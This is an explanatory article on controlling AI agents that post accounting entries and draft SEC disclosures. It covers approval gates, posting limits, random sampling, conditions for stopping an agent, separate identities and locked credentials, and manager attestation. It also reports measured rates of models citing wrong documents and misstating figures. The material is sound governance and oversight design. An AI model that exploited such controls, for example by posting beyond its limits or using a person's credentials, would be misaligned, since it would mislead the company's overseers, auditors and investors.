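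The approver also has to open the documents. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave AI models bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for journal entries with citations. In their detailed tests, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents, and firmer instructions about citations barely helped. An approver who only checked that a document was attached would have passed those entries, though newer models may do better. The approval screen should also list contracts for which the agent proposed no accrual.

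For significant judgements, Uniqus wants reviewers to write down what they expect before they read the agent's reasoning, and sometimes to redo the work. The controller would read the email, write down an expected figure of about $8,000, and only then open the draft.

The approver needs to know enough to disagree with the agent. COSO recommends that companies define posting authority by role and separate the people who configure an agent from those who review its output. The manufacturer's controller could approve the repair accrual, but the systems accountant who wrote the agent's instructions could not. Fulmore would list the approvers by name in the close checklist. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* also includes acceptance of the output and accountability for it among the controls a company should build.

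Limits on amounts are an old idea. O'Reilly's *Use Automated Error-Checking* describes input screens that restrict the size of an entry and the accounts a user may post to. A company can apply the same restrictions to an agent, but small entries can add up to a material error, so the agent also needs a limit on its total for the period. A small entry can also rest on a guess, so some judgements should go to a person whatever the amount. Uniqus wants companies to enforce such limits technically. An instruction to the agent is weaker, because the model may not follow it. Lee would also give each agent a human sponsor, an expiry date and a way to revoke its authority.

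Each agent should have its own identity in the company's systems, with only the access it needs. Uniqus would prohibit agents from using a person's login and would separate the agent that interprets documents from the one that posts. The agent that reads invoices could not change suppliers' bank details. A conventional review of user access may miss what an agent can do through its tools. Lee notes that some agents browse and click through systems as a person would. He recommends confining them to approved sites, logging their sessions and raising an alert when they go beyond their task.

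COSO and Uniqus do not set a rule for what happens if nobody responds to an approval request in time. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells audit software, describes gates where the system waits for a person. Waiting is also the safer default for a ledger, because if silence counted as approval, entries would get the least scrutiny when staff were busiest.

But leaving out a valid accrual is also an error. If the controller is ill on the last day of the close and the $38,000 stays in the queue, December's expenses are too low. The gate therefore needs a deadline well before the close ends, a named deputy and a list of outstanding items that someone must resolve before the period closes. COSO suggests tracking how long exceptions wait, and Uniqus recommends that each have an owner and a documented outcome.

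Changes to the agent also need approval. In COSO's example of a reconciliation agent that posts matches above a set confidence level, several people must approve any change to that level, and someone checks a sample of entries afterwards. Uniqus controls changes to prompts, tools, data and model versions in a similar way. It tests the whole workflow on cases with known answers, including some the developers have never seen. It sets the pass marks beforehand because deadline pressure might otherwise lower them. Before an agent first goes live, Uniqus also runs it alongside the existing process, including at a period end, without letting it post to the ledger.

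A vendor can change a model without renaming it. Uniqus suggests giving the agent a fixed set of test cases at intervals and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This may reveal that something has changed, though not exactly when or why.

### Should a model ever post?

A stricter approach keeps the model away from the ledger altogether. The model may read documents and make proposals, but deterministic software, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, does the calculations and the posting. In *Beyond LLM Wrappers*, Kumar GS and Tanniru (2026) describe this division for large language models (LLMs): "LLMs decide what should be computed; deterministic engines compute it." They argue that without deterministic software, a finance chief cannot approve a payment schedule, because running the same query again might produce a different one.

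*Mnemosyne* (2026), a research paper on AI-generated workflows, describes a process in which the model submits a proposal that identifies the record, the proposed change and the assumptions behind it. Ordinary software checks the proposal against fixed constraints and the current records. It adds the proposal to a permanent log if it passes and otherwise records only the rejection. For the weekend repair, the model would extract the date, the supplier and the $8,000 from the email. The software would check that December was still open and that nobody had already accrued the repair, add the $8,000 to the $30,000, and post the entry once the controller approved it.

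The *FinBalance* tests support leaving the arithmetic to software. Tumpati and colleagues asked six models for accounting entries and a final balance sheet, and the best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. When the researchers ran the models' own entries through an ordinary ledger program, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 26 to 41 percentage points for four of the six, including DeepSeek Chat, which went from 6.7% to 47.3%. The models are not the newest, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. But there is still little reason to use a model for sums, because, as ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes, an LLM will "probably" get the answer right while a calculator "definitely will".

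Some of the school's advocates sell what they recommend. Kumar GS and Tanniru work for Finteract AI, and Embat, which describes the same principle on the website treasuryXL, sells an AI agent for corporate treasurers. Kumar GS and Tanniru report that a single agent fabricated or misstated something in roughly 7–9% of financial recommendations, and that checks against structured records cut the rate to below 1%. Those figures come from observing 15 deployments, without a randomised comparison. Huang and colleagues' academic system divides the work in a similar way, so that the model cannot invent a numerical result.

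An approver is still needed when fixed software does the arithmetic. Even with perfect arithmetic, DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the wrong balance sheet more than half the time. If the repair cost $18,000 but was entered as $8,000, the software would still add $8,000 to the $30,000.

KPMG's work with controllers suggests that some companies use AI to write ordinary code. People can test this code and it gives repeatable results, but it has the same blind spots as any other fixed rule.

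### Cost, delay and rubber-stamping

Approving 4,000 accruals at three minutes each would take 200 hours, or a full week's work for five people, at the busiest point of the month. INTHEBLACK's article acknowledges that too much human involvement can use up the time an agent saves.

Supporters reply that the depth of review should depend on the risk. Fulmore would lightly check a small, rule-based bank match but give an agent's accrual estimate the same review as an analyst's. Elggren and colleagues put accounts payable accruals in their middle tier, where people monitor the process and step in for exceptions. Under that scheme, the manufacturer's routine $30,000 accruals might not need individual approval, though the repair estimate probably would.

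Approval can also delay the close. In one of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting caused a reconciliation system to flag many matches as exceptions, and the close finished two days late. The remedy was an automatic check of exchange rates each morning and a dashboard for the controller. These measures avoid false alarms, but they do not help when the queue is full of difficult entries that deserve attention.

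KPMG expects companies to move gradually from relying heavily on human review to using more automated controls as they gain confidence in the models. It advises boards to make any such shift intentionally and based on risk, with tests to show that the new supervision works. Bryan Sng, who co-founded a company that sells AI accounting agents, told INTHEBLACK that firms should reduce oversight only when they have evidence of reliability, "not just because three months have passed".

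The most serious objection is that approvers may rubber-stamp entries. Uniqus says that if the approver checks an entry only quickly, the agent has effectively made the judgement. The company may then be worse off than with no approval, because its records show a review that never really took place. Lee adds that the company must know whether the agent had authority for that exact action, as well as whether a human reviewed the output.

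Supporters answer that companies can test the reviewers too. Uniqus recommends having someone independently redo a sample of approved entries, and keeping evidence that reviewers questioned the agent's work as well as approved it. Whether this is enough depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how much they have to review. A controller with 4,000 entries to approve will probably skim them, but one who receives only the 60 that contain estimates has time to read the supporting emails.

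## The case for posting first and attesting afterwards

If the manufacturer's controller reads only the 60 accruals that contain estimates, 3,940 remain. He can click through them before they post, or let the agent post them and spend the time looking for errors afterwards. Supporters of posting first think it is safer as well as cheaper. They argue that a hurried glance at every entry catches little, and that automatic checks on all the entries and a careful look at some should catch most of the errors that matter before anyone outside the company relies on the accounts. They claim this only for routine entries that are within limits and that the company can reverse.

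### Software already posts without a person

Companies stopped reading every entry long before they had AI agents. Oracle's *Automatic or Manual Journal Posting* explains how a company can set criteria in advance, based on an entry's period, source and category, and have the system post any entry that meets them. Oracle suggests manual posting for infrequent, unscheduled entries. The North Carolina Office of the State Controller gives instructions for scheduling automatic journal posting. In SAP's software, if a customer pays $998 on a $1,000 invoice and the tolerance allows it, the system posts the $2 difference automatically. Certinia's *Posting Journals* lists reversing entries and cash matching among the types that post automatically. Securities firms also let software trade within limits.

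Oracle's main reason for automatic posting is to stop people from editing entries on their way in from another system, such as the one that holds supplier invoices. An edit would leave the two systems permanently out of balance.

People may still approve entries before they are posted automatically. If a company has switched on journal approval, each batch goes through approval first, according to Oracle's *How can I run the AutoPost process?* Work counted as automated may also involve human review. In *Is your accounting team doing too much manual work?*, Perry Wiggins, finance chief of the benchmarking organisation APQC, reports that the median organisation automates 30% of its general accounting journal lines and top performers average 58%. He adds that a supervisor must still review and sign off automated work "to ensure systems are working as intended". That sounds more like a check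 on the system than on each entry, although he also wants people to approve entries.

Much of the case for posting first rests on volume. An IBM study based on 2022 data divides organisations by whether they process more than 1.5 million journals a year. At three minutes each, 1.5 million journals would take 75,000 hours, roughly the working year of 40 people. Microsoft's *Automated Journal Entry Posting* describes how the company's finance department automated more than 50,000 repetitive entry templates, with checks for duplicates and an audit log. Microsoft puts the saving at 17,000 hours and $233,000 a year. That is about $14 an hour, so the money is a modest part of the case, at least for Microsoft.

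These older tools follow fixed rules and an agent does not, which weakens the precedent. Small-business software is a closer precedent. Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) reports that its AI has automatically reconciled more than 100 million bank transactions while still in beta. Xero aims to handle over 80% of bank statement lines this way, leaves low-confidence matches for a person, and lets customers switch the feature on or off for each account. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* describes an agent that matches certain payroll and bill payments by itself and notifies the user afterwards, while other transactions require a click. Workday's design is more cautious. In *Reconcile AI Matches Individually*, a person reviews and accepts the AI's matches after the automatic run.

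The figure of a hundred million transactions does not show how many were wrong, and most small businesses do not have to satisfy the SEC. Still, the products show that many customers will accept unattended work if they can see it and undo it.

### Undoing an entry

An accountant reverses an entry by posting a second one with the debits and credits swapped. If an agent accrued $30,000 for a month in which the contractor did no work, the reversal takes $30,000 off both maintenance expense and accrued liabilities. Both entries stay in the ledger, so anyone can see what happened. Some newer products make this a single step. Insightful Accountant's *Xero Rolling Out JAX-powered Automatic Bank Reconciliation* describes a "remove and redo" function for each transaction that Xero's AI reconciles.

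Reversing a wrong entry before the books close keeps the error out of the period's published figures. After the close, the correction usually falls into the next period. For example, if December's expense was overstated, it stays too high and January's comes out too low. If the error is found after publication, the company may have to restate its figures.

Reversing an entry also doesn't correct any work that already relied on it. If the system has divided the $30,000 among three product lines, or someone has used it to calculate the tax charge, that work must be redone. An entry that came from another system must be corrected there too, or their records won't match. Mistakes in accruals are easier to undo than most, because the accountant reverses accruals anyway when the invoice arrives.

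### COSO's reconciliation agent

The most useful official example comes from COSO's February 2026 guidance, in which a company sets up an AI agent to compare two sets of records. The agent posts a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exceptions. It queues everything else for a person, with enough context for them to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence, a sample of later entries and continued monitoring of the model's behaviour.

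COSO does not say what the threshold should be or how to validate it. Matches that a model scores at 97% may not be right 97% of the time, so the company has to test the scores on old records whose correct matches it knows. Suppose the agent scores 1,600 old matches at 95% or higher and gets eight of them wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. It scores another 200 between 90% and 95% and gets 12 of those wrong, or 6%. A threshold of 95% looks defensible. Lowering it to 90% to clear the queue would more than double the number of errors. COSO lists the temptation to do this as a risk, which it calls "threshold creep".

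An appendix to the guidance sets out conditions for automated posting more generally:

- The company assigns posting authority by role and separates configuration from review.
- Exceptions go to a review queue, and the company tracks how many are waiting and how long they take to clear.
- The company locks the agent's settings, requires more than one person to approve a change and checks afterwards that results are stable.
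- Every unattended posting leaves a full audit trail, and anyone who overrides the agent attaches a reason.
- The company tracks errors and reversals, and people periodically redo reconciliations by hand.

None of these conditions requires a person to approve a match that clears the threshold. In COSO's other example, the AI missed a supplier's switch to quarterly billing, and the accounting team did not respond by approving every accrual.

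However, a company can't treat the example as permission. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the document is guidance on applying COSO's 2013 framework, not an update to it or a complete list of risks and controls. Reconciliation is also an easy case because the agent matches two records that already exist, and a wrong match often leaves an unmatched item that someone will notice. But if an agent accrues $8,000 for an unbilled repair, there may be nothing else in the ledger to contradict the figure until the invoice arrives.

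### Crowe's three tiers

Crowe's scheme helps to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Elggren and colleagues match the amount of human involvement to the risk of the task:

| Tier | Typical work | The person's role | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Manual journal entries, fair value estimates, forecasts | Reviews and approves the output before anyone uses it | Everything in tier 2, plus real-time review |
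| 2 (moderate risk) | Accounts payable accruals, reconciliations, support for the close | Monitors the process and steps in on exceptions | Everything in tier 3, plus sampling, monitoring of exception rates and periodic reviews of governance |
| 3 (low risk) | Data extraction, support for matching | Sets the rules and periodically reviews output for exceptions | Change management, logging, approval and checks for drift |

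COSO's reconciliation agent would fall into tier 2. The entry for the weekend repair belongs in tier 1, even though it is an accounts payable accrual, because it is based on a guess.

The evidence a company keeps also changes. When a person approves the output, Elggren and colleagues expect a sign-off, a repeat of the work or supporting documents. They expect different evidence if a person only supervises the agent: exception logs, a history of how the company set and tuned the thresholds, and proof that someone resolved alerts on time. They note that finance departments do not yet use supervised agents widely, partly because it is harder to say who owns the results. Attestation offers an answer by requiring one named person to sign for what the agent posted.

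### How fast an error grows

Suppose the manufacturer has a second agent that posts 1,000 small, everyday entries each working day, averaging $2,000 each. A misstatement of $5 million would be material to the company. After a model update, the agent reads delivery notes for free replacement parts as purchases, so 5% of its entries now record amounts the company does not owe.

That is 50 wrong entries and up to $100,000 a day. The error reaches $2 million after 20 working days and $5 million after 50. A quarter has a little over 60 working days, so a mistake that began in the first week could be material before the quarter ended. Other error rates give very different deadlines:

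| Entries that are wrong | Misstatement per day | After 5 working days | After 20 working days | Working days to $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | 250 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | 50 |
| 25% | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $10 million | 10 |
| 100% | $2 million | $10 million | $40 million | 2.5 |

The figures are for entries of average size that are wrong by their full amount and all in the same direction. If the agent made each of the 50 entries 10% too high, the daily error would be only $10,000. If it swapped the debit and credit in an entry, the error would be twice the entry's amount.

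A monthly review would find the 5% error when it had reached 40% of materiality. But the $5 million has to cover every mistake in the accounts, so the agent can be allowed only part of it. If the risk owner allows the agent a tenth, or $500,000, someone has to find a 5% error within five working days.

Even a weekly review would be too slow for the worst failures. An agent that posted everything twice would add $2 million a day and cause a material error on the third day. Only an automatic limit on the day's total could reliably stop that in time.

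### What 299 clean entries prove

The controller can estimate the error rate by drawing entries at random and checking each against its documents. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or 4.95%. So if he finds no errors in 299 entries, he can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If he finds one error, he needs to check 473 entries in total to say the same.

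Checking a month's sample of 299 entries for ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. Approvers would need the same time to skim a single day's 1,000 entries for three minutes each.

It is better to spread the checks over the month. Checking 15 random entries a day adds up to 300 over 20 working days and gives an earlier warning. If 5% of the agent's entries are wrong, a day's sample has a 54% chance of including at least one error, and a week's 75 entries have a 98% chance. The controller would then probably discover the delivery-note problem before it passed $500,000.

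This assumes that he recognises every error he sees. If he recognises only six in ten, finding none in 299 entries supports an error rate below about 1.7%, not 1%.

A clean sample is also poor protection against a rare, large error, because the error rate counts entries, not dollars. Suppose the agent misreads a currency and overstates one entry by $5 million, which could be material. If it posts 20,000 entries that month, its error rate is 0.005%, and a random sample of 299 has only a 1.5% chance of including the bad one. A limit on the size of each entry protects against such errors much better than a larger sample would.

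The sample also doesn't cover entries posted after a change to the model. If the controller finishes his checks on Friday and the vendor updates the model over the weekend, he has good evidence about the old version, but the new version's error rate could be zero or 20%. He has to start counting again, and at 15 entries a day it would take him a month to check another 300. He should check many more each day in the first few days after a change.

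Finally, a sample of posted entries can't reveal one that the agent failed to post.

### A scheme for the everyday entries

These calculations suggest most of the terms of an attestation scheme. The amounts below are invented, and a company whose entries cluster at month-end would need different daily limits. Once the risk owner approves the terms, they serve as management's general authorisation.

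| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Entries the agent may post | Matches between existing records; rent and other fixed recurring entries; accruals at the purchase order price for work the plant has confirmed; scheduled reversals |
| Entries that need approval first | Estimates, top-side entries, changes to a closed period, dealings with executives or affiliates, and anything that releases a payment |
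| Limits | $20,000 per entry, and per contract in any month; $3 million and 1,500 entries a day |
| Independent checks | Each night, ordinary software compares entries with purchase orders, looks for duplicates and lists confirmed work that has no entry |
| Sampling | 15 random entries a day and every entry above $10,000; 60 random entries a day for five days after any change to the agent |
| Review | Accountants check the sample by the next working day, and the controller goes through the results weekly |
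| End of the period | For the last two working days of the close, the agent drafts and a person approves |
| Reversal | An accountant who does not configure the agent can reverse one entry or a whole batch, normally within a day |

The limit per entry is $20,000, or 0.4% of the $5 million materiality threshold, so 250 entries at the limit would have to be wrong for the errors to reach materiality. The limit also applies to each contract, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting a $30,000 accrual in two. If the agent posted everything twice, the daily limits would halt it after about $1 million of duplicates.

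Ordinary accounting software can enforce some of this. MYOB's *To Set Up Automatic Release of General Ledger Batches* gives the example of a company that releases batches under $1,000 automatically and reserves larger ones for users with an approver's role. SAP's *Managing Posting Authorizations* explains how to cap the amount that each user may post in one document. Users not assigned to a group get the default limits, which usually suit most employees. An unassigned agent would therefore get an ordinary employee's limits, even though it posts far more entries. SAP's caps apply to single documents and items, so the daily total needs a separate control.

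The nightly checks should not use the agent's model, which might repeat the mistake. They could include software that looks for unusual entries. However, rule-based tests find only known patterns and can raise many false alarms (*Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, 2026). Machine learning may do better, but *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) found no earlier study of which kinds of anomaly end up on a review list of fixed length. If an accountant has time for 50 alerts a day, the company needs to know whether the agent's typical mistakes would be among them. They might not be, because a mistake that the agent makes 50 times a day may soon stop looking unusual.

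The scheme also needs conditions under which the agent stops posting and goes back to drafting:

- It reaches a daily limit.
- Two errors with the same cause turn up in a week's sample.
- Accountants reverse more than 1% of a week's entries.
- The nightly checks fail to run, or nobody reviews the sample for two days.
- Someone changes the model, the instructions or the limits without approval.
- The number of exceptions doubles or halves from one week to the next.

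A fall in exceptions can mean that the agent has become overconfident or that someone has loosened a threshold. Elggren and colleagues advise companies to watch for any change in the number or pattern of exceptions. Deloitte also recommends tracking the volume and size of transactions and how often people override the AI, and warns that "set-and-forget" does not work.

Stopping quickly does little good if the company is slow to notice the problem. In another of COSO's cases, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in contracts. A vendor's update made the system worse at reading scanned documents. The team restored the old version within 24 hours of deciding to act, but the check that flagged the problem ran only once a quarter. At the manufacturer, a 5% error that ran for a quarter would exceed $6 million.

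A stop also sends 1,000 entries a day back to people who no longer have 50 hours a day to read them, and managers will be reluctant to order one during the close. The company can make a stop more manageable by limiting it to the affected type of entry and agreeing in advance who will help with the queue.

### What the manager signs

The person who signs should be responsible for the accounts concerned, understand the entries and have had no part in configuring the agent. At the manufacturer that is the controller. He signs each month before the close ends, and the finance chief can then rely on his statement, among other evidence, when certifying the company's reports. It might read:

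> In April the agent posted 20,000 entries totalling $40 million. My staff and I checked 300 entries drawn at random, and all 212 above $10,000, against documents that the agent did not write. We found one error in the random sample, a $1,900 repair recorded in the wrong month, and corrected it. We have followed up every item on the nightly lists except the nine attached, worth $31,000. Nobody changed the agent's model, instructions or limits during the month. I did not configure the agent. I know of no other error in these entries that we should correct before the books close.

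A sample can't establish that all the entries are correct, so the statement doesn't claim that they are. If the controller finds one error in a sample of 300 entries, he can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.6%. He would find it hard to sign the statement without checking the sample, because he would have to invent the numbers.

COSO's definition of AI reliance affects which records the manufacturer should keep to support the signature. In COSO's example of a company that is not relying on AI, the agent suggests matches and the control owner redoes all of them or a sample. Under the manufacturer's scheme, the agent has already posted the entries and nobody redoes most of them, so the company is probably relying on the agent. If so, it should keep details of the agent's set-up and a record of why it chose its sample and how it resolved the exceptions.

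### Payments, late discovery and empty signatures

Critics object that some entries trigger events that reversing the entry cannot undo. When an agent records a supplier's invoice as due, the next payment run may send the money. The scheme requires approval for any entry that releases a payment. A company could also let the agent post the invoice but block the payment until a person clears it. These controls deal with direct payments, but indirect ones are harder to spot. For example, a sales entry might trigger a commission, or a purchase entry might count towards a supplier's rebate. The company has to find out which other systems use a type of entry before adding it to the list.

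The reviewer might also find an error too late. Daily sampling makes this unlikely for common errors, but the risk is higher near the end of the period. If an error starts on the last day of posting, only one day's sample can catch it, and that sample would miss an error affecting 5% of entries 46% of the time. The agent therefore goes back to drafting before the close ends.

The accounting firm EY reads COSO's guidance as moving control earlier, by gathering evidence of how AI shapes a judgement in real time as well as checking the final output. A log that records the agent's inputs and steps as it posts would provide some of that evidence. The log wouldn't stop a bad judgement from reaching the ledger, which is a good reason to exclude entries that require judgement from those an agent can post before attestation.

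Supporters of posting first tend to overlook that each reversed entry is a record of an error that the company's preventive controls let through, whereas a mistake in a rejected draft never enters the books. KPMG advises companies to consider whether problems with an AI system's design or output also indicate control deficiencies. A single $1,900 reversal would hardly matter and may show that the later check works, but fifty with the same cause would call for a proper evaluation, even if the accountants had corrected every one in time.

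The most damaging objection is that the attestation may become a formality. UWCISA's *Governing What You Build* (2026), a commentary on COSO's guidance, observes that AI outputs sometimes inform decisions without anyone asking hard questions about how the system produced them. A controller who has signed eleven clean statements may not look carefully before signing the twelfth, especially if he is under pressure to close the books on time.

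Supporters reply that approvers are also tempted to sign off without checking, a thousand times a day, and that a sample is small enough for a second person to recheck. Each month an accountant from another team could redo 30 of the 300 sampled entries without seeing the first reviewer's results. The company could also add a few entries with known errors to the review file, though never to the ledger, and count how many the reviewers find. If they miss most of them, the controller should not sign, and the agent should go back to drafting entries for approval before posting.

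## Why disclosures are treated more strictly than ledger entries

An accountant who finds a wrong accrual before the books close can reverse it without anyone outside the company knowing. Once the company publishes a figure, investors may trade on it within seconds, and a public correction may make them wonder what else is wrong. Liability can arise at publication, even if the company corrects the statement the same day.

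The ride-hailing company Lyft had such an accident in February 2024. Its earnings release forecast that a profit margin would widen by 500 basis points (five percentage points) instead of 50. The shares rose by more than 60% in after-hours trading before the finance chief corrected the number on a call with analysts. Lyft blamed a clerical error, not AI. Under the manufacturer's sampling scheme for ledger entries, an accountant would have looked at the figure the next working day, after the shares had already moved.

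### Deciding what to disclose

Rule 13a-15(e), as printed in the eCFR's *Controls and procedures*, requires disclosure controls that get information to management so that it can make "timely decisions regarding required disclosure". Management makes those decisions before the report is published. An agent can collect the facts, but if it also chose what to publish and published it, it would be making those decisions instead of management.

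In *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the SEC explained that these controls cover material non-financial information as well as the accounts. It prescribed no particular procedure but recommended a disclosure committee that considers whether information is material and whether the company must disclose it, and reports to senior management. Members usually include the controller, the general counsel and the head of investor relations.

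A committee is useful for reviewing agents' drafts because its members know things that no document contains. An agent drafting from the ledger might describe the manufacturer's emergency repair as a one-off cost, but someone on the committee may have heard that the machine is failing and that a new one costs $20 million.

The SEC has also stated that inadequate disclosure procedures can violate section 13(a) of the Exchange Act even if no flawed disclosure results, according to FindLaw's *Proactive Planning Key to Effective Disclosure Controls and Procedures*. In 2021 the SEC fined the title insurer First American about $488,000 over its disclosure controls. The company had made public statements about a data leak while its senior executives did not know that security staff had found the flaw behind it months earlier. An agent that drafts a statement from incomplete files could put executives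 in the same position.

### Signatures and access to EDGAR

Companies file their reports through the SEC's EDGAR system, where signatures appear as typed names. Under Rule 302(b) of Regulation S-T, each signatory must also sign a separate authentication document "before or at the time" of filing, and the company must keep it for five years. Signatories had to sign this document by hand until the SEC's *Electronic Signatures in Regulation S-T Rule 302* (2020) changed the rule. The current text, in the eCFR's *Signatures*, allows electronic signatures, but only after the person has signed a paper by hand agreeing that their electronic signature is legally equivalent to their handwritten one.

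The law firm Perkins Coie explains that a person must adopt an electronic signature with the intent to sign, using a credential that only one person possesses and controls. If an agent held the finance chief's credential, the finance chief would no longer have exclusive control of it.

The rule prevents officers from signing after publication, but it doesn't make them read the final text. Officers often sign their pages early, and a lawyer holds the pages until the document is ready. If an agent edits the report in the meantime, the signature is still formally valid. The company should lock the text once the officers approve it, and have ordinary software confirm that the filed version is identical.

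Access to EDGAR also depends on named people. Under rules that took full effect on 15 September 2025, everyone who acts for a company on EDGAR needs individual credentials and may not share them (SEC, *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management*, 2025). Most companies must have at least two account administrators, who confirm each year that everyone with access is still authorised.

However, a person does not have to submit each filing manually. When the SEC adopted these rules in 2024, it offered machine-to-machine connections that use security tokens instead of a login for each submission. A person must log in every 30 days to generate a new user token. The SEC expected some companies to build systems that schedule filings, so software can transmit an annual report when no one is present.

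The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025) requires the individual who connects this way to use their own token. If a company gave an employee's token to an agent, the agent's filings would look like the employee's own. Uniqus would prohibit this kind of borrowed identity. A safer design keeps the token in a separate, conventional program that transmits only versions that a person has released.

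The company's own software also has to limit what the agent can file. One commenter asked the SEC for separate permissions for each form, so that an outside firm trusted with reports of insiders' trades could not file an annual report. The SEC had no plan to add them, partly because EDGAR accepts about 525 types of submission. It pointed out that administrators receive a notice when an outside firm files for them and can then withdraw the firm's authority.

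That notice may come too late, because EDGAR can distribute a filing within seconds. In October 2012 Google's financial printer filed a draft earnings release hours early and without authorisation, with a placeholder where the chief executive's quotation should have been. The shares fell about 9% before trading stopped. EDGAR's automatic checks cover things like format, fees and security codes, so they would not catch a mistake like this. An agent could usefully send test filings, which EDGAR checks but does not publish, as long as it cannot switch them from test to live.

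### Regulation FD and the stray forecast

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") restricts what a company may tell analysts and investors in private. If the company intentionally gives them material nonpublic information, it must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly once a senior official learns of it, and at the latest within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

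A person therefore has to check before any deliberate disclosure that the information is already public or about to be. After an accidental disclosure, a senior official has to recognise what happened and get the information published. A mistake can still be found afterwards, but the remedy is to publish information the company had meant to keep private. A company that let an agent answer analysts' emails without review might also struggle to argue that a leak was accidental.

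COSO gives an illustrative example of how such a leak could begin. A communications team uses a generative AI assistant to draft quarterly shareholder letters, and one draft includes unpublished internal financial forecasts. COSO does not suggest that the letter went out.

The company could have violated Regulation FD by sending the letter to some shareholders before the public saw it. Publishing it to everyone at once would have avoided that problem, but the company would still have issued a forecast that nobody had decided to issue. The forecast might also have lacked the cautionary wording that helps protect forward-looking statements from lawsuits.

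The team reconfigured the assistant to block unpublished financial metrics unless investor relations validated them. Most new figures in a quarterly letter are unpublished until the company reports its results, so in practice a person approves the numbers. In a similar COSO case, an assistant's draft emails to customers occasionally revealed confidential product plans, and the company began requiring human review before drafts went out.

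### Liability for misleading statements

SEC Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over its content and over whether to communicate it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a company cannot pass responsibility to the software that wrote the statement.

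Because shareholders must prove scienter, an honest mistake by an agent would not normally amount to fraud. But a policy of publishing text that nobody has read would help shareholders argue that the company was reckless. If a manager who attests after release finds a material error, it becomes much harder for the company to defend repeating the statement or leaving it uncorrected.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material misstatements in a registration statement, the document it files to sell securities to the public, even if it was careful and did not intend to mislead. Many companies incorporate their annual and quarterly reports into these documents by reference, so an agent's mistake in an annual report can end up there. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume I)* also warns that misstatements or omissions of fact in a submission may be a federal crime,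 but only if they are made knowingly and wilfully.

The rules require human acts at different points:

| Rule or system | When a person must act | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure controls | Before each report | Receives the information and decides what to disclose |
| Disclosure committee (recommended, not required) | Before release | Judges whether information is material and whether the company must disclose it |
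| Rule 302(b) | Before or at filing | Signs the authentication document |
| EDGAR access | At set-up, every year, and every 30 days for automated filing | Authorises users, confirms the list and renews the token |
| Regulation FD | Before a deliberate private disclosure, or promptly after an accidental one | Checks what is public, or has the information published |
| Antifraud rules | At no fixed step | Reviews the statement before publication, which is evidence of care |

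### How far an agent may go

These rules leave much of the preparation to software. In May 2025 the reporting consultancy Falcon Windsor and the technology company Insig AI published *Your Precocious Intern*, a British study based on interviews and other research with 40 companies, and on the annual reports of the FTSE 350 from 2020 to 2024. The study recommends generative AI for routine disclosure, but not for opinions, forward-looking statements or the final check. Investors in the study wanted opinions and decisions to remain with the people responsible for them.

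The same division works reasonably well for a US company:

| Work | What the agent may do | What people do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Data tagging | Choose and apply the tags | Review new or changed tags and anything that fails an automatic check |
| Notes to the accounts | Draft routine notes from the ledger, contracts and last year's text | Trace figures and claims to their sources, and write or rewrite anything that needs judgement |
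| Management's discussion | Calculate changes, gather explanations and draft factual passages | Decide on the reasons, risks and outlook |
| Earnings release | Fill in tables from approved figures and compare the text with them | Approve the final text and release it |
| Current report | Watch for events that may require a report, and prepare a draft | Decide whether the company must report, and sign |

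Data tags are labels that let software read a report. For example, a tag might identify a number as maintenance expense for 2026 in US dollars. An agent can suggest tags quickly, and conventional programs can check whether the amounts, dates and signs agree with the text.

Disclosure notes need more care than ledger entries because they combine figures with claims about policies, contracts and disputes. A note on lease accounting policy may hardly change from year to year, but a note on a lawsuit depends on a lawyer's view of the likely outcome. An agent tidying the wording could change "reasonably possible" to "unlikely".

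Management's discussion must also explain known trends and uncertainties. If maintenance expense rises by 12%, an agent can calculate the increase and find the invoices that account for it, but management has to judge whether the increase will continue. COSO would require citations for all material outputs of this kind and a record of any disagreement between reviewers.

An earnings release is short, so reading every word takes little time, and investors are likely to trade on it faster than on any other document. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, advises companies to check any claims about AI in their earnings scripts. An agent might catch an extra zero by comparing the release with the approved forecast, but a person should send the release.

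Current reports on Form 8-K announce events such as a major contract or the departure of a chief executive, and most are due within four business days. If the manufacturer signs a major supply agreement on a Monday, the report is due on Friday. Lawyers who learn of the contract on Thursday have only a day left, so an agent that reads new contracts the day they arrive could help a great deal. But the agent may wrongly dismiss a contract as routine, and then nobody will see a draft, so the lawyers should review the larger contracts it dismissed as well as the drafts it prepared.

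The SEC confirmed in 2002 that current reports do not need the two officers' certifications. They still fall under disclosure controls, and an authorised officer signs them. The four-day deadline is a reason to automate the search and drafting, but it leaves ample time for someone to read a few pages.

### Banks' regulatory returns

Banks also report to supervisors, who use the figures to monitor capital and risk. The main US return is the Call Report, which banks generally file within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The chief financial officer signs a declaration about its accuracy. Two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, attest that they have examined the report and that it is correct to the best of their knowledge.

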